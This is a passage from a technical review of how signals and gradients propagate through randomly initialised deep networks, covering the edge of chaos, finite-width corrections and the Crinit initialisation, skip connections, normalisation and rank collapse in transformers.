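They conclude that true dynamical isometry is impossible at this point. Pennington and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion because they assumed the signal has size q* in every layer. That assumption is reasonable a short distance from the end of the edge of chaos. At σ_w² = 1.05, q* is 0.025 and the variance depth scale ξ_q is about 20 layers, so in most layers of a 200-layer network the signal has settled at q* and the mean squared stretching factor is 1.

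The power-law decay also explains why the neural tangent kernel becomes proportional to the output correlation at infinite depth. The weights of layer l contribute the covariance of the signals at that layer times the squared gradient factor between that layer and the output. The covariance is proportional to 1/l and the gradient factor to l/L, so their product is proportional to 1/L for every layer. The kernel is then a constant times the average correlation over all layers, and this average approaches the output correlation because most layers have a correlation close to it.

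Predictions on new inputs fade in proportion to 1/L everywhere on the edge except at its end. But even there, if the final correlations are nearly the same as the initial ones, the kernel's predictions are little better than a linear model's. A network of finite width can learn more, because its kernel can change during training.

### Neurons that saturate

At the other extreme, far along the edge, the signal is so large that most tanh neurons output values close to −1 or +1. Bukva and colleagues expected networks to learn best between these extremes, where outputs are spread as evenly as possible between −1 and +1. They calculated that this happens when the signal size is π²/12, or about 0.82. On the edge, the signal has this size at σ_w² = 2.

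In one experiment, 100-layer tanh networks with 784 neurons per layer were trained on MNIST, starting from points all along the edge of chaos. Apart from nearly linear networks, all points worked equally well up to a certain weight variance, beyond which accuracy fell. Where it fell depended on the learning rate. At a rate of about 10⁻³, the drop came near σ_w² = 2.5, where the bias variance is about 0.3. At smaller rates, it came at larger weight variances, in some cases almost ten times the predicted value of 2.

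An even spread of outputs therefore marks roughly where accuracy can begin to drop, rather than the optimum that Bukva and colleagues had conjectured. The drop also depends on training time. They compared accuracies after 30 and 100 epochs, and they note that the differences might disappear with unlimited training.

They attribute the drop to saturation, since a saturated neuron has a small derivative. But everywhere on the edge, the average squared gradient stays steady from layer to layer. The Jacobian's singular values do become more spread out, because a few unsaturated neurons carry most of the gradient. κ also increases, from 0.174 in the erf network with σ_b² = 0.05 to about 0.25 in the tanh network at σ_w² = 2. The experiment cannot separate these causes, because they all change together along the edge.

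The 300-layer networks of Ghavasieh and colleagues, which trained for only ten epochs, needed a very small bias variance. This is consistent with Hayou and colleagues' rule, which gives a bias variance of about 0.0001 for tanh at this depth. Bukva and colleagues may have found tolerance at much larger bias variances because their networks were shallower and trained for longer.

Ghavasieh and colleagues propose a different predictor of trainability, the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the settled signal strength √q* responds to a change in the weight variance. It becomes infinite at σ_w² = 1 when the network has no biases, but adding biases leaves only a finite peak near σ_w² = 1, which shrinks as the bias variance grows. The line through these peaks meets the edge of chaos only at (σ_w², σ_b²) = (1, 0). In their experiments, training began to succeed at this line, and the trainable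 region narrowed as the peak shrank.

They conclude that susceptibility predicts learning more reliably than closeness to the edge of chaos. The evidence supports this conclusion for their networks, but it doesn't necessarily support their explanation. Where the susceptibility is largest, the signal is also small, so similarities decay slowly, the signal size takes many layers to settle, and φ′ is nearly the same for every neuron. Any of these could explain the better training.

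### Does the best start favour one class?

Compression has a side effect that is easy to see in an untrained classifier. If a network represents all images in nearly the same way, it assigns nearly all of them to the same class. Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Meets Trainability*, connect this initial preference with mean-field theory. (The bias in their title is this preference, not the bias parameters of the neurons.)

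For each output neuron, they compare two variances. One is the variance of the neuron's average output over all inputs from one random start to another, and the other is the variance between inputs within a single network. Their ratio γ is related to the correlation by

γ = c/(1 − c).

With two classes, the fraction of inputs assigned to the first class is Φ(δ√(γ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and δ is a standard Gaussian random variable that depends on the random weights. The fraction is close to one half when γ is small and approaches 0 or 1 as γ grows.

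The gap 1 − c falls as 1/(κL) on the edge, so γ grows as κL. In the 200-layer erf network with σ_b² = 0.05, γ is above 30, and about half of random initializations assign more than 99% of inputs to one class. Bassi and colleagues conclude that the initialization that trains best is strongly biased toward one class. They report that training on the edge removes this bias early, whereas in the ordered phase it lasts much longer because the gradients vanish. They warn that short trial runs can mislead because the results may still reflect the initial bias.

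This preference is more plausibly a by-product of the correlations approaching 1 than an aid to learning, since ordered networks have an even stronger preference and train worse. The end of the tanh edge is also an exception to their conclusion, because two unrelated inputs remain unrelated there at any depth. For the random data that their theory assumes, γ therefore stays at zero and the network starts out neutral.

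### Is the edge necessary or sufficient?

To train well, a network that starts on the edge of chaos also needs a small κ and an evenly spread Jacobian. In tanh networks, this means a small bias variance and, at great depth, orthogonal weights. The 4,000-layer network with Gaussian weights and tanh networks with saturated neurons started on the edge but learned very slowly.

A network of finite depth only has to start close to the edge of chaos, not exactly on it. Bukva and colleagues call the edge "a necessary but not sufficient condition for optimal trainability", but their experiments along the edge cannot show that it is necessary. Near the edge, ξ_c ≈ 1/|χ_1 − 1|, so the rule L ≲ 6ξ_c requires χ_1 to be within about 0.12 of 1 for 50 layers and within 0.0006 for 10,000. The factor of 6 depends on training time, and chaotic networks can fit their training data outside this range if the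 learning rate is small enough. But for a plain network with thousands of layers that has to learn in a practical number of steps and classify new data, the range is so narrow that the edge is necessary in practice.

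## What finite width changes

For very deep networks, the range of suitable weight variances is so narrow that small errors in the theory matter. The formulas for χ_1 and ξ_c assume infinite width. In a layer of N neurons, an average over the neurons typically differs from its expected value by a relative amount of about 1/√N, and these errors compound with depth.

### Why a product with mean one usually shrinks

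Caesar gives an example. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the average squared distance over many networks stays the same at any depth. But most networks have about as many factors of 1.1 as of 0.9, and 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99, so in a typical network the squared distance falls by 1% every two layers. After 1,000 layers it is down to 0.7% of its initial value. A few networks with unusually many factors of 1.1 keep the average from falling.

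The logarithm of the product is a sum of random steps, or a random walk. The steps here are ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095 and ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105, so the walk drifts down by 0.005 per layer on average.

In a random network, the factor for one layer is σ_w² times an average over N neurons. This average equals its expected value times 1 + ε, where ε is a random error with mean zero. Since ln(1 + ε) is about ε − ε²/2, the expected logarithm of the average is lower than the logarithm of its expected value by about half the variance of ε. That variance is proportional to 1/N. In a linear network with Gaussian weights it is 2/N, so at σ_w² = 1 the logarithm falls by an average of about 1/N per layer.

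After L layers, the walk's total drift and variance are both proportional to L/N, so the ratio of depth to width determines how far a typical network departs from the infinite-width theory.

### The ratio of depth to width

Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, studied how the input-output Jacobian of a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2 changes the length of a fixed unit vector. They proved that as depth L and width N grow together, the logarithm of the resulting squared length becomes Gaussian, with mean −β/2 and variance β. If all layers have the same width, β is about 5L/N. For 96 layers of 64 neurons, β is 7.5. The average squared length is still 1, but the median is only 0.02.

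The order of the two limits matters. If the width goes to infinity first, the logarithm is zero at any depth. If the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width, the logarithm falls without limit. (The paper prints plus infinity for the second case, which must be a slip, because each layer lowers the logarithm on average.)

Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, connected the ratio of depth to width with training. They proved that the variation in signal size between the layers of a ReLU network grows exponentially with the sum of 1/N over the hidden layers, where N is a layer's width. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the signal that reaches it. They conjecture that training suffers because the weights in some layers then hardly change, while in others a single step replaces most of their initial values.

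To test this, they trained five designs of fully connected network on MNIST and counted the epochs until accuracy on new images reached 20%. Three designs had equal numbers of layers with 10 and 30 neurons, in different orders. The other two had 15 or 20 neurons in every layer. The three mixed designs and the 15-neuron design took about the same number of epochs. At a given depth, these four have the same sum of 1/width over their layers, since 1/10 + 1/30 = 1/15 + 1/15. The 20-neuron design took fewer epochs at every depth, although it has as many neurons as the mixed designs.

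The number of neurons alone therefore does not explain the result. To keep the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths constant, width must grow in proportion to depth. When Hanin and Rolnick made the width equal to the depth, a network with 100 layers reached 20% accuracy sooner than one with 10. That is only twice the accuracy of guessing, so these experiments measure how soon learning starts and provide little evidence about final accuracy.

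Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, keep the width fixed and let the depth grow. Their networks have no biases and use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative pre-activations by a slope α instead of setting them to zero. They prove that the logarithm of the signal's length, divided by the number of layers L, converges to a fixed number, the Lyapunov exponent. The logarithm's fluctuations around this linear trend are Gaussian and grow as √L.

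He initialization, the usual choice for leaky ReLU, keeps the mean square of the signal constant, but at finite width its Lyapunov exponent is negative. With two neurons per layer and α = 0.1, the exponent is −0.82, so a typical signal loses more than half its length in every layer. Kogler and colleagues derive a formula for the exponent and propose a larger weight variance that makes it zero. The signal's size still fluctuates randomly, so the paper also suggests drawing about √L initializations for a network with L layers and keeping one whose output has a suitable size. The theorem fails for plain ReLU because all the neurons in a narrow layer can be off at once, which erases the signal.

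### The edge of chaos for a typical network

The edge of chaos concerns the distance between two inputs, which the results above do not cover for tanh. Caesar calculated the random walk of this distance. When the distance is small, each layer changes the logarithm of its square by an average of

ln χ_1 + a_1/N,

and adds b_1/N to the variance. The constants a_1 and b_1 depend on the activation function and the signal size. For ReLU, a_1 is −2.5, in agreement with Hanin and Nica. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, on the infinite-width edge, a_1 is −1.68 and b_1 is 3.99.

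Most of a_1 comes from taking the logarithm of a fluctuating average. The rest comes from fluctuations of the signal size around q* and from chance alignment between the signal and the difference between the two inputs.

Caesar checked the formulas with simulations that sample each layer's pre-activations without drawing weight matrices. This works because, if the weights are Gaussian, the pre-activations are exactly Gaussian given the previous layer, at any width. Their variances and covariance depend only on a few averages over that previous layer. At widths of 64 and 256, the measured drift agreed with the theory to within 1 or 2% at most points along the edge.

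On the infinite-width edge, ln χ_1 is zero, so only a_1/N remains. The typical squared distance then shrinks by a factor of e every N/1.68 layers, which is 38 layers for a width of 64 neurons and 179 for a width of 300. Typical pairs of inputs therefore have a finite depth scale even where ξ_c is infinite.

Erdmenger and colleagues found that their trainable region did not follow ξ_c and attributed this to finite width. At their usual width of 784, a_1/N is only about 0.2% per layer, which matters very close to the edge but can hardly explain a deviation further away.

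The typical distance stays steady only if ln χ_1 = −a_1/N, which requires χ_1 to be slightly above 1. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, this moves the edge up by about 7.9/N in σ_w². With 64 neurons, the edge moves from 1.76 to 1.88, and in simulations it is at about 1.90. The shift is larger near the end of the edge at (1, 0), where χ_1 responds only weakly to the weight variance. Without biases, the edge for 64 neurons is at σ_w² = 1.31 instead of 1.

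On the infinite-width edge, the squared distance averaged over networks grows by roughly 0.3/N per layer, while the typical one shrinks by 1.68/N. In the example with 1.1 and 0.9, the average stays constant because the factors are independent. In a tanh network, however, the signal size takes a few layers to return to q*, so large factors tend to follow one another and the average of their product exceeds 1. Keeping the average constant therefore requires a weight variance slightly below the infinite-width edge.

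Caesar uses this to resolve a disagreement between calculations and simulations. Grosvenor and Jefferson, and separately Terin, had calculated the edge and found no shift at order 1/N, while simulations had found the transition at a larger weight variance. The calculations average over networks, whereas a simulation of a single network shows typical behaviour. The calculations also expand in powers of L/N. A shift of the edge by an amount of order 1/N multiplies the squared distance by e^(kL/N), where k is a constant. At small depth this looks like an ordinary correction, 1 + kL/N. It is recognisable as a shift only once the depth is comparable to the width.

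Gradients follow the same random walk because the Jacobian and its transpose have the same singular values, so they stretch randomly oriented vectors by factors with the same distribution. This argument holds at any width without assuming fresh backward weights, but it requires the gradient at the output to point in a random direction, which a real loss does not guarantee. Caesar therefore also measured cross-entropy gradients for MNIST images and found the same drift within the error.

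In Caesar's simulations of tanh networks with 64 neurons per layer, backpropagation through 96 layers reduced the median squared gradient to 8% of its starting value on the infinite-width edge, but only to 83% on the corrected edge. The average on the infinite-width edge rose to 1.6 times its starting value, so calculating only the average would miss that the squared gradient shrinks at least twelvefold in half of the networks.

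### Is the boundary sharp in a single network?

In *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, Tamai, Okubo and colleagues compare the edge of chaos with the transition to an absorbing state, which a system can enter but never leave. Two identical signals form such a state because they remain identical in all later layers. They estimated how fast a tiny difference between two signals grows or shrinks over 100,000 layers of a tanh network. In very narrow networks, the difference shrank at every weight variance they tried, so these networks have no chaotic phase. With 50 neurons per layer, the growth rate was already close to its infinite-width value.

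Near the transition, 1 − c* and 1/ξ_c grow in proportion to the distance from the edge, as the corresponding quantities do in the simplest models of absorbing states. Rescaling the depth by κ (the constant that governs compression on the edge) and the distance from the edge by a second constant makes the curves for several smooth activation functions coincide. Convolutional networks instead appear to follow the laws of directed percolation, a model of spreading between neighbouring sites. This is plausible because a convolution mixes only neighbouring positions.

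Tamai and colleagues found that, at finite width, the average of 1 − c decays faster than the infinite-width theory predicts, and they fitted the extra decay with a rate proportional to 1/N. This is compatible with the growing average above, which applies only to very small distances. At larger distances, compression acts most strongly on the few networks that would otherwise keep the average high.

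In *Revisiting Deep Information Propagation*, D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues (2025) mapped the boundary between the phases. They sent two inputs through random erf networks with 1,000 layers of 100 neurons, varied the weight and bias variances, and recorded how far apart the signals were at the end. As Caesar notes, such maps use a fixed random seed, so every point uses the same random numbers, only scaled differently. The boundary was intricate, and more detail appeared as they zoomed in.

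To measure this, they covered the boundary with smaller and smaller squares and counted how many they needed. How fast this number grows as the squares shrink gives the box dimension, which is 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a filled area. They estimated about 1.85 for fully connected networks and 1.8 for convolutional ones, and described the boundary as fractal.

These dimensions may be too high, because D'Inverno and colleagues tried many thresholds for counting two signals as separate and reported the largest result. The boundary also can't be fractal at all scales in exact arithmetic. Each of the 1,000 layers is smooth, so the final distance between the signals is a smooth function of the two variances, and for almost any threshold the boundary is a smooth curve under enough magnification. The maps still show that a single network with ten times as many layers as neurons per layer has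 no simple dividing line between order and chaos. Near the boundary, a tiny change in the weight variance can probably alter the outcome as much as a new random draw.

They also backpropagated two random output gradients through networks with 400 layers of 50 neurons and mapped the distance between the results. The map had a boundary of dimension about 1.6. They know of no mean-field theory for this experiment, but the existing theory of gradients covers it. Backpropagation is linear, so the difference between the two results equals the result of backpropagating the difference between the output gradients, and χ_1 determines its size.

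### What a better weight variance cannot remove

The corrected edge removes the drift of the random walk but leaves its variance. For tanh, the logarithm of the squared distance has a variance of about 4L/N after L layers of width N. With 96 layers of 64 neurons, the squared distance is typically about 12 times larger or smaller than its median.

Caesar sent 200 pairs of nearby inputs through each of 1,000 networks and found that about 40% of this variance is common to all pairs in a network. The common part multiplies all distances by the same factor, so rescaling the output could undo it. The other 60% differs from pair to pair and obscures which inputs were originally close together.

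In a second experiment, Caesar measured how much information about similarity survives to the last layer. He passed pairs of inputs with initial gaps 1 − c between 0.001 and 1 through the same tanh network, then fitted a curve relating each pair's final gap to its initial one. If the curve is steep and the points lie close to it, you can tell from the last layer how similar the inputs were. Comparing the variance along the curve with the scatter around it gives a number of bits per pair. This is only a proxy for the true information, because it treats the scatter as Gaussian noise.

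On the part of the edge where the signal is small, the result depends only on N/L and is close to

½ log₂(1 + 1.2 N/L).

Finite width sets a second limit on depth, which applies even where ξ_c is infinite. At 40 layers, a network with 64 neurons per layer transmits about 0.8 bits per pair, and one with 512 neurons per layer transmits about 2 bits. Like the limit set by ξ_c, this one is gradual. According to the formula, once the depth L is much larger than the width N, doubling the depth halves the information.

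Orthogonal weights weaken this limit because they preserve lengths, so only the activation function makes distances fluctuate. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, the predicted a_1 is −0.51 instead of −1.68, and in simulations the edge moved about a quarter as far as with Gaussian weights. The measured drift was 13 to 18% weaker than predicted, and Caesar has not found the reason.

This helps explain how the plain convolutional network with 10,000 layers could learn with only 128 channels. At initialization, it acts on each image position as a fully connected network of width 128, so L/N is 78. At a bias variance of 0.00002, Gaussian weights would shrink the typical squared distance by a factor of about 10³⁵. Interpolating between Caesar's values for orthogonal weights suggests that they would shrink it by a factor of less than 2.

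Compression reduces the information too. As q* increases along the edge, the number of bits stays the same at first and begins to fall at about

κL ≈ 2.

Caesar recommends the largest signal that satisfies κL ≈ 2, because a smaller one makes the network more nearly linear without preserving more information. For tanh this gives q* = 0.31 at 32 layers and 0.14 at 96. At κL ≈ 2, the gap between two unrelated inputs shrinks from 1 to about 1/3, while the gap between two nearly identical inputs hardly changes. The value of 2 comes from the measurements, and no theory predicts it. Hayou and colleagues' rule sets κL to about 1, half that value.

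### Training narrow networks

Caesar combined these results in an initialization rule called Crinit. It chooses q* from κL ≈ 2, uses the edge of chaos for the network's actual width, and sets the first layer's weights so that the signal starts at q*. The main test used tanh networks with 96 layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST for two epochs using SGD with momentum. For each initialization rule, a pilot run selected one of three learning rates, and 100 new networks were trained at that rate. The table gives their average accuracy on new images.

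| Initialization | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| σ_w² = 1, no biases (LeCun's rule for Gaussian weights) | 71.3% | 94.3% |
| infinite-width edge at the chosen q* | 89.3% | 95.5% |
| edge corrected for width (Crinit) | 90.3% | 95.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the choice of q* and the first layer, which are the same in the last two rows. With Gaussian weights, the 1/N correction adds about one percentage point, with a standard error of 1.2 points. In a larger test with 1,000 pairs of 32-layer networks, the correction did not change accuracy, but the corrected networks reached 85% training accuracy about 4% sooner.

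Crinit's first layer helps mainly because its weights start smaller than usual, so plain gradient descent changes them by a larger fraction at each step. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, 96-layer networks with Crinit reached 79.8% accuracy after two epochs, compared with 75.4% with a standard first layer.

Caesar also searched for the best weight variance for networks without biases on Fashion-MNIST. The search selected 1.19 and 1.41, which lie on either side of the calculated edge at 1.31. This is some evidence for the corrected edge, but the grid was too coarse to locate the optimum precisely.

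Another test set the weight variance to keep the typical length of a single signal constant, as Kogler and colleagues propose for leaky ReLU. In ReLU networks with 32 layers of 64 neurons, this raised accuracy on MNIST from 91.0% to 92.0%, but at 96 layers accuracy remained just below 50%. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by the same number changes the size of its signals but not the correlations between them, so this method can't prevent the loss of similarity. Kogler and colleagues report improved learning, but their correction is largest in much narrower networks, where the signal itself soon vanishes.

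With 96 layers of 32 neurons, L/N is 3, and none of the tanh networks with Gaussian weights trained well on MNIST. They reached 68.4% accuracy on the infinite-width edge and 66.0% with Crinit, compared with 30.7% for LeCun's rule. On the infinite-width edge, the typical squared distance and squared gradient shrink by a factor of about 37 over the depth of the network. The corrected edge avoids this, but at such a small width it requires a larger signal, which compresses similarities too much. No bias variance avoids both problems.

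A leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.74 did much better at the same depth and width, averaging 89.4% over the 78 of 100 networks that did not diverge. So a depth of three times the width does not always prevent plain networks from training. Two epochs are also too few to show what the tanh networks could eventually have learned.

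## Skip connections, normalisation and attention

Few networks in use today are plain stacks of layers. Image classifiers and language models nearly always have skip connections and normalisation layers, and language models also use attention. Each of these changes the recursion for the correlation between two inputs, and therefore changes the depth scale.

### Skip connections with scaled branches

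A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. Researchers call the bypassed layer a branch. Suppose a network has L such layers and gives each branch a weight of 1/√L:

h(l+1) = √(1 − 1/L) h(l) + (1/√L) [W φ(h(l)) + b].

Here h(l) stands for all N values in layer l. The random weights and biases have mean zero, so the branch's output is uncorrelated with h(l), and the two mean squares add in the proportions 1 − 1/L and 1/L. A signal that starts at the plain network's fixed point q* therefore stays there. The products of two inputs' signals add in the same proportions, so the correlation map becomes

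c → (1 − 1/L) c + (1/L) C(c),

where C is the correlation map of the plain network with the same variances.

The new map has the same fixed points as C, but its slope at c* is 1 − (1 − χ_c*)/L. For large L this gives

ξ_c ≈ L/(1 − χ_c*).

For tanh and erf, χ_c* is positive, so ξ_c is longer than the network at any depth. In the ordered erf network with σ_w² = 1.0 and σ_b² = 0.05, a plain stack of 200 layers is 28 depth scales deep and shrinks the gap 1 − c from 0.4 to about 10⁻¹³. When the same 200 layers have scaled skip connections, ξ_c is about 1,500 layers and the gap falls only to 0.34.

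Gradients change just as little. Each layer multiplies the squared gradient by 1 + (χ_1 − 1)/L, so the whole network multiplies it by e^(χ_1 − 1). In the chaotic erf network with σ_w² = 2.0, the squared gradient grows by 17%, compared with a factor of 3 × 10¹² over 200 plain layers.

Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, use the same recursion with a fixed skip weight w in place of √(1 − 1/L). They trained 50-layer ReLU classifiers on ImageNet with SGD and no normalisation. Accuracy on new images rose from 63.7% without skip connections (w = 0) to 72.4% at w = 0.5 and 75.0% at w = 0.9. A standard ResNet, which has skip connections and batch normalisation, reached 76.3%. The gain cannot come from a longer ξ_c, because the plain network was already at ReLU's critical point, where ξ_c is infinite. Differences between inputs still shrink as a power of depth at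 that point, and skip connections slow this down because they give the branch's map a weight of only 1 − w².

### Skip connections without scaling

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, gave the first mean-field treatment of skip connections. They did not scale the branches, so the signal grows with depth. In a tanh network each branch adds a bounded amount, and the signal size after l layers is roughly proportional to l. Layer l then supplies about 1/l of the total. Near the fixed point, it multiplies the correlation's distance from c* by

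1 − δ/l,

where δ is 1 minus the slope of the branch's correlation map. Over L layers these factors multiply to about L^(−δ).

Yang and Schoenholz calculated that δ lies between 0.36 and 0.5 for tanh, depending on the relative size of the branch's weights and biases. At δ = 0.36, the distance falls by a factor of e each time the network becomes 16 times deeper. The network has no fixed depth scale, because each further factor of e takes more layers than the last.

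Gradients cannot vanish in these networks, because the skip path alone carries them back at full size, but they do grow. As the signal gets larger, more tanh neurons saturate and each layer adds less to the growth. The logarithm of the squared gradient therefore increases as √L instead of L. For σ_w² = 1 in the simpler of their two designs, the leading term of the formula gives a squared gradient that grows by a factor of about 40,000 over 100 layers and 1.7 × 10⁹ over 400. In a plain network with the same growth over 100 layers, the factor over 400 would be 3 × 10¹⁸.

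ReLU does not saturate, so its signals grow exponentially, and in one set of simulations they overflowed the computer's number format after about 100 layers. The error signals also grow exponentially as they travel back through the network. But the two trends cancel in the weight gradients, which have about the same size in every layer.

Yang and Schoenholz then trained networks on MNIST to see which of these quantities predicted accuracy on new images. For tanh networks, gradient growth predicted accuracy. The largest weight variance that still gave the best accuracy was inversely proportional to depth, which keeps the amount of growth fixed. For ReLU and related activations, the distance between two inputs' signals at the last layer predicted accuracy. The best networks had the largest distance possible without overflow, even where this meant larger gradient growth. The convergence of the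 correlation did not predict performance in any of the experiments. ξ_c describes this convergence in a plain network, so the original explanation of the depth limit does not apply to these residual networks.

### Normalisation makes plain networks chaotic

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each pre-activation to have mean zero and variance one over a batch of examples. This cancels the biases and the scale of the weights, so changing σ_w² and σ_b² does not affect the signal and cannot bring the network to the edge of chaos.

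For ReLU and large batches, a short calculation gives the effect on small differences. Deep in the network, the normalised pre-activations of two examples are uncorrelated, with variance 1. After ReLU their mean square is 1/2. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, the outputs for the two examples still have an average product of 1/(2π). Subtracting the batch average removes this shared part and leaves a variance of (1 − 1/π)/2. Dividing by the standard deviation then multiplies squared differences by 2/(1 − 1/π), while ReLU itself halves them by switching off half the neurons. One layer therefore multiplies them by

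π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.467.

*A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* proves that the squared gradient grows by a factor of about 1.47 per layer, and by more if batches are smaller. This gives a gradient depth scale of 2.6 layers and about 2 × 10⁸-fold growth over 50 layers. The proof also covers other activation functions if all examples in a batch end up equally similar to each other. Growth is slowest in a linear network, where the factor is (B − 2)/(B − 3) per layer for a batch of B examples.

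Correlations within a batch converge almost as fast. The slope of their map is 0.733, so ξ_c is 3.2 layers. Dividing 0.733 by 1.467 gives 1/2, so the correlation between two examples' gradients halves in every layer, as Balduzzi and colleagues had calculated.

To find the trainable depth, the paper trained ReLU networks with 384 neurons per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using SGD and RMSProp. Networks deeper than about 50 layers failed to train at every batch size. The theoretical curve on these charts is 16 gradient depth scales, or 42 layers for large batches. The multiple of 16 was again fitted, and the charts show accuracy on new images. Experiments that changed the growth rate support the theory more strongly. Making tanh or ReLU more nearly linear over the range of their inputs slowed the growth, and the trainable depth increased as the theory predicts.

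A 40-layer network can train even though its squared gradients grow several-million-fold. The paper found that the first training step largely corrects the imbalance. In that step, the exploding gradients make the early layers' weights very large, and with batch normalisation a layer's gradient is inversely proportional to the size of its weights. In much deeper networks the correction overshoots, and the early layers then hardly change for the rest of training.

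This growth can be avoided. In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Meterez et al. (2023) constructed a linear network with batch normalisation whose gradients stay bounded at any depth if the inputs are linearly independent. In experiments, they found similar behaviour with reshaped versions of some nonlinear activation functions.

Layer normalisation normalises across the neurons of one example instead of across a batch. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, calculated that placing it after each ReLU raises the slope of the correlation map at c = 1 from 1 to 1.467, the same as for batch normalisation. It also removes the shared positive part of the outputs and enlarges what remains, as batch normalisation does. In their 20-layer example, nearly all pairs of inputs produce almost unrelated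 outputs with layer normalisation and almost identical outputs without it.

Normalisation alone also did little to help train deeper networks in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. With SGD and no skip connections, batch normalisation raised the accuracy of a 50-layer network from 63.7% to 72.6%. At 101 layers, accuracy was 41.6% without normalisation, 43.4% with batch normalisation and 28.6% with layer normalisation.

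With skip connections, the exponential growth in normalised networks becomes a power of depth. Martens and colleagues describe an argument by Soham De and Samuel Smith, who noted that normalised branches all add about the same amount to the signal. Block l therefore supplies a share of about 1/l, as in the tanh networks with unscaled branches. Growth factors of the form 1 + a/l then multiply to about L^a over L blocks.

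### Activation functions matched to the depth

Skip connections preserve correlations by keeping each layer close to a linear map. A plain network can do the same with an activation function that is closer to linear the deeper the network is. Deep Kernel Shaping, a method from Martens and colleagues, shifts and rescales the activation function's input and output so that the signal size stays at 1, unrelated inputs stay unrelated, and the slope of the whole network's correlation map at c = 1 is modest, usually 1.5.

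In a plain stack of L layers, each layer then has a slope of 1.5^(1/L). With 100 layers the slope is 1.004, just inside the chaotic phase, and ξ_c and |ξ_∇| are both about 250 layers or more. Doubling the number of layers doubles both scales, so the network's depth is never more than about 0.4 times either scale.

Zhang and colleagues' tailored rectifier is a leaky ReLU whose slope α for negative inputs depends on the depth. With the weights scaled to keep the signal size constant, its correlation map is

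c → c + [(1 − α)²/(π(1 + α²))] (√(1 − c²) − c arccos c).

α is chosen so that the last layer's outputs for two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.9 or 0.95. For 100 layers and a target of 0.9, α is about 0.57. In an ordinary ReLU network of the same depth, where α = 0, the correlation would be 0.996.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that a ReLU network with skip connections has the same map. The two maps match when the skip weight w satisfies w² = 2α/(1 + α²). To keep the final correlation at 0.9, the squared branch weight 1 − w² has to fall roughly as 14/L. At the start of training, a tailored rectifier is therefore equivalent to a skip connection with a branch weight proportional to 1/√L.

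The table shows accuracy on new ImageNet images after 90 epochs. K-FAC is an optimiser that adjusts its steps using an estimate of the loss's curvature. Softplus is a smooth approximation of ReLU.

| Layers | Optimiser | Plain ReLU, edge of chaos | Deep Kernel Shaping (softplus) | Tailored rectifier | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | K-FAC | 72.6% | 74.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% |
| 50 | SGD | 63.7% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
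| 101 | K-FAC | 71.8% | 73.9% | 74.2% | 77.8% |
| 101 | SGD | 41.6% | 68.3% | 70.0% | 77.9% |

With SGD, the plain ReLU network loses 22 percentage points when its depth doubles, while the network with tailored rectifiers loses 1. Both have an infinite ξ_c, so the depth scale does not distinguish them. They differ in how close to 1 the correlation between two inputs gets by the last layer.

None of the plain networks matches the ResNets after 90 epochs. Training for 180 epochs with K-FAC narrows the tailored rectifier's gap to 0.6 points at 50 layers and 1.7 at 101. Martens and colleagues focused on training speed and used an automatic search to find a learning-rate schedule for each method, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the 2016 experiments. When trained with K-FAC, their plain 101-layer networks fitted ImageNet as fast as a ResNet, but not when trained with SGD, and they did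 a few percentage points worse on new images. The gap depends so much on the optimiser that skip connections and batch normalisation must help training in ways other than preserving correlations at the start.

### Attention and rank collapse

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as short pieces of text, and represents each token by a vector. In each layer, attention gives each token a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, and a small fully connected network then processes each token separately. The similarity between tokens within one input matters as well as the similarity between inputs, because the tokens have to remain distinguishable.

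Attention computes its averaging weights from the tokens. If the matrices that produce these weights are small at initialisation, every token gets nearly the same average. Without skip connections, all tokens would then become nearly identical after a single layer. This is called rank collapse, because the matrix of token vectors approaches rank one.

With a skip connection, the attention branch has squared weight β and the skip path has squared weight 1 − β. If the attention average is the same for every token, it cancels from the difference between two tokens, so each attention layer multiplies their squared distance by 1 − β. The depth scale is −1/ln(1 − β), or about 1/β layers when β is small. Setting β = 1/L makes the depth scale about equal to the network's depth L, as it does for the fully connected layers.

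*Signal Propagation in Transformers* concludes that rank collapse at initialisation hinders training. Larger attention matrices avoid it but can cause the opposite problem, in which attention concentrates on very few tokens and training becomes unstable. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* calls this entropy collapse.

*Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues, 2024) analyses complete transformer layers with attention, tanh networks, normalisation and skip connections. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that all tokens have the same size and that every pair forms the same angle, and it tracks that size and angle through the layers. In the ordered phase, the tokens collapse onto a line. In the chaotic phase, they move apart until they form a regular simplex, with a fixed angle between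 every pair.

They calculate two exponents for the untrained network. The angle exponent is the rate at which a small angle between tokens grows or shrinks from layer to layer, and the gradient exponent is the corresponding rate for gradients. In a plain network, χ_1 determines both. In a transformer they can differ, probably in part because attention shrinks differences between tokens but not changes that affect all tokens alike. Gradients can therefore vanish or explode whether angles shrink or grow, which gives four combinations instead of two.

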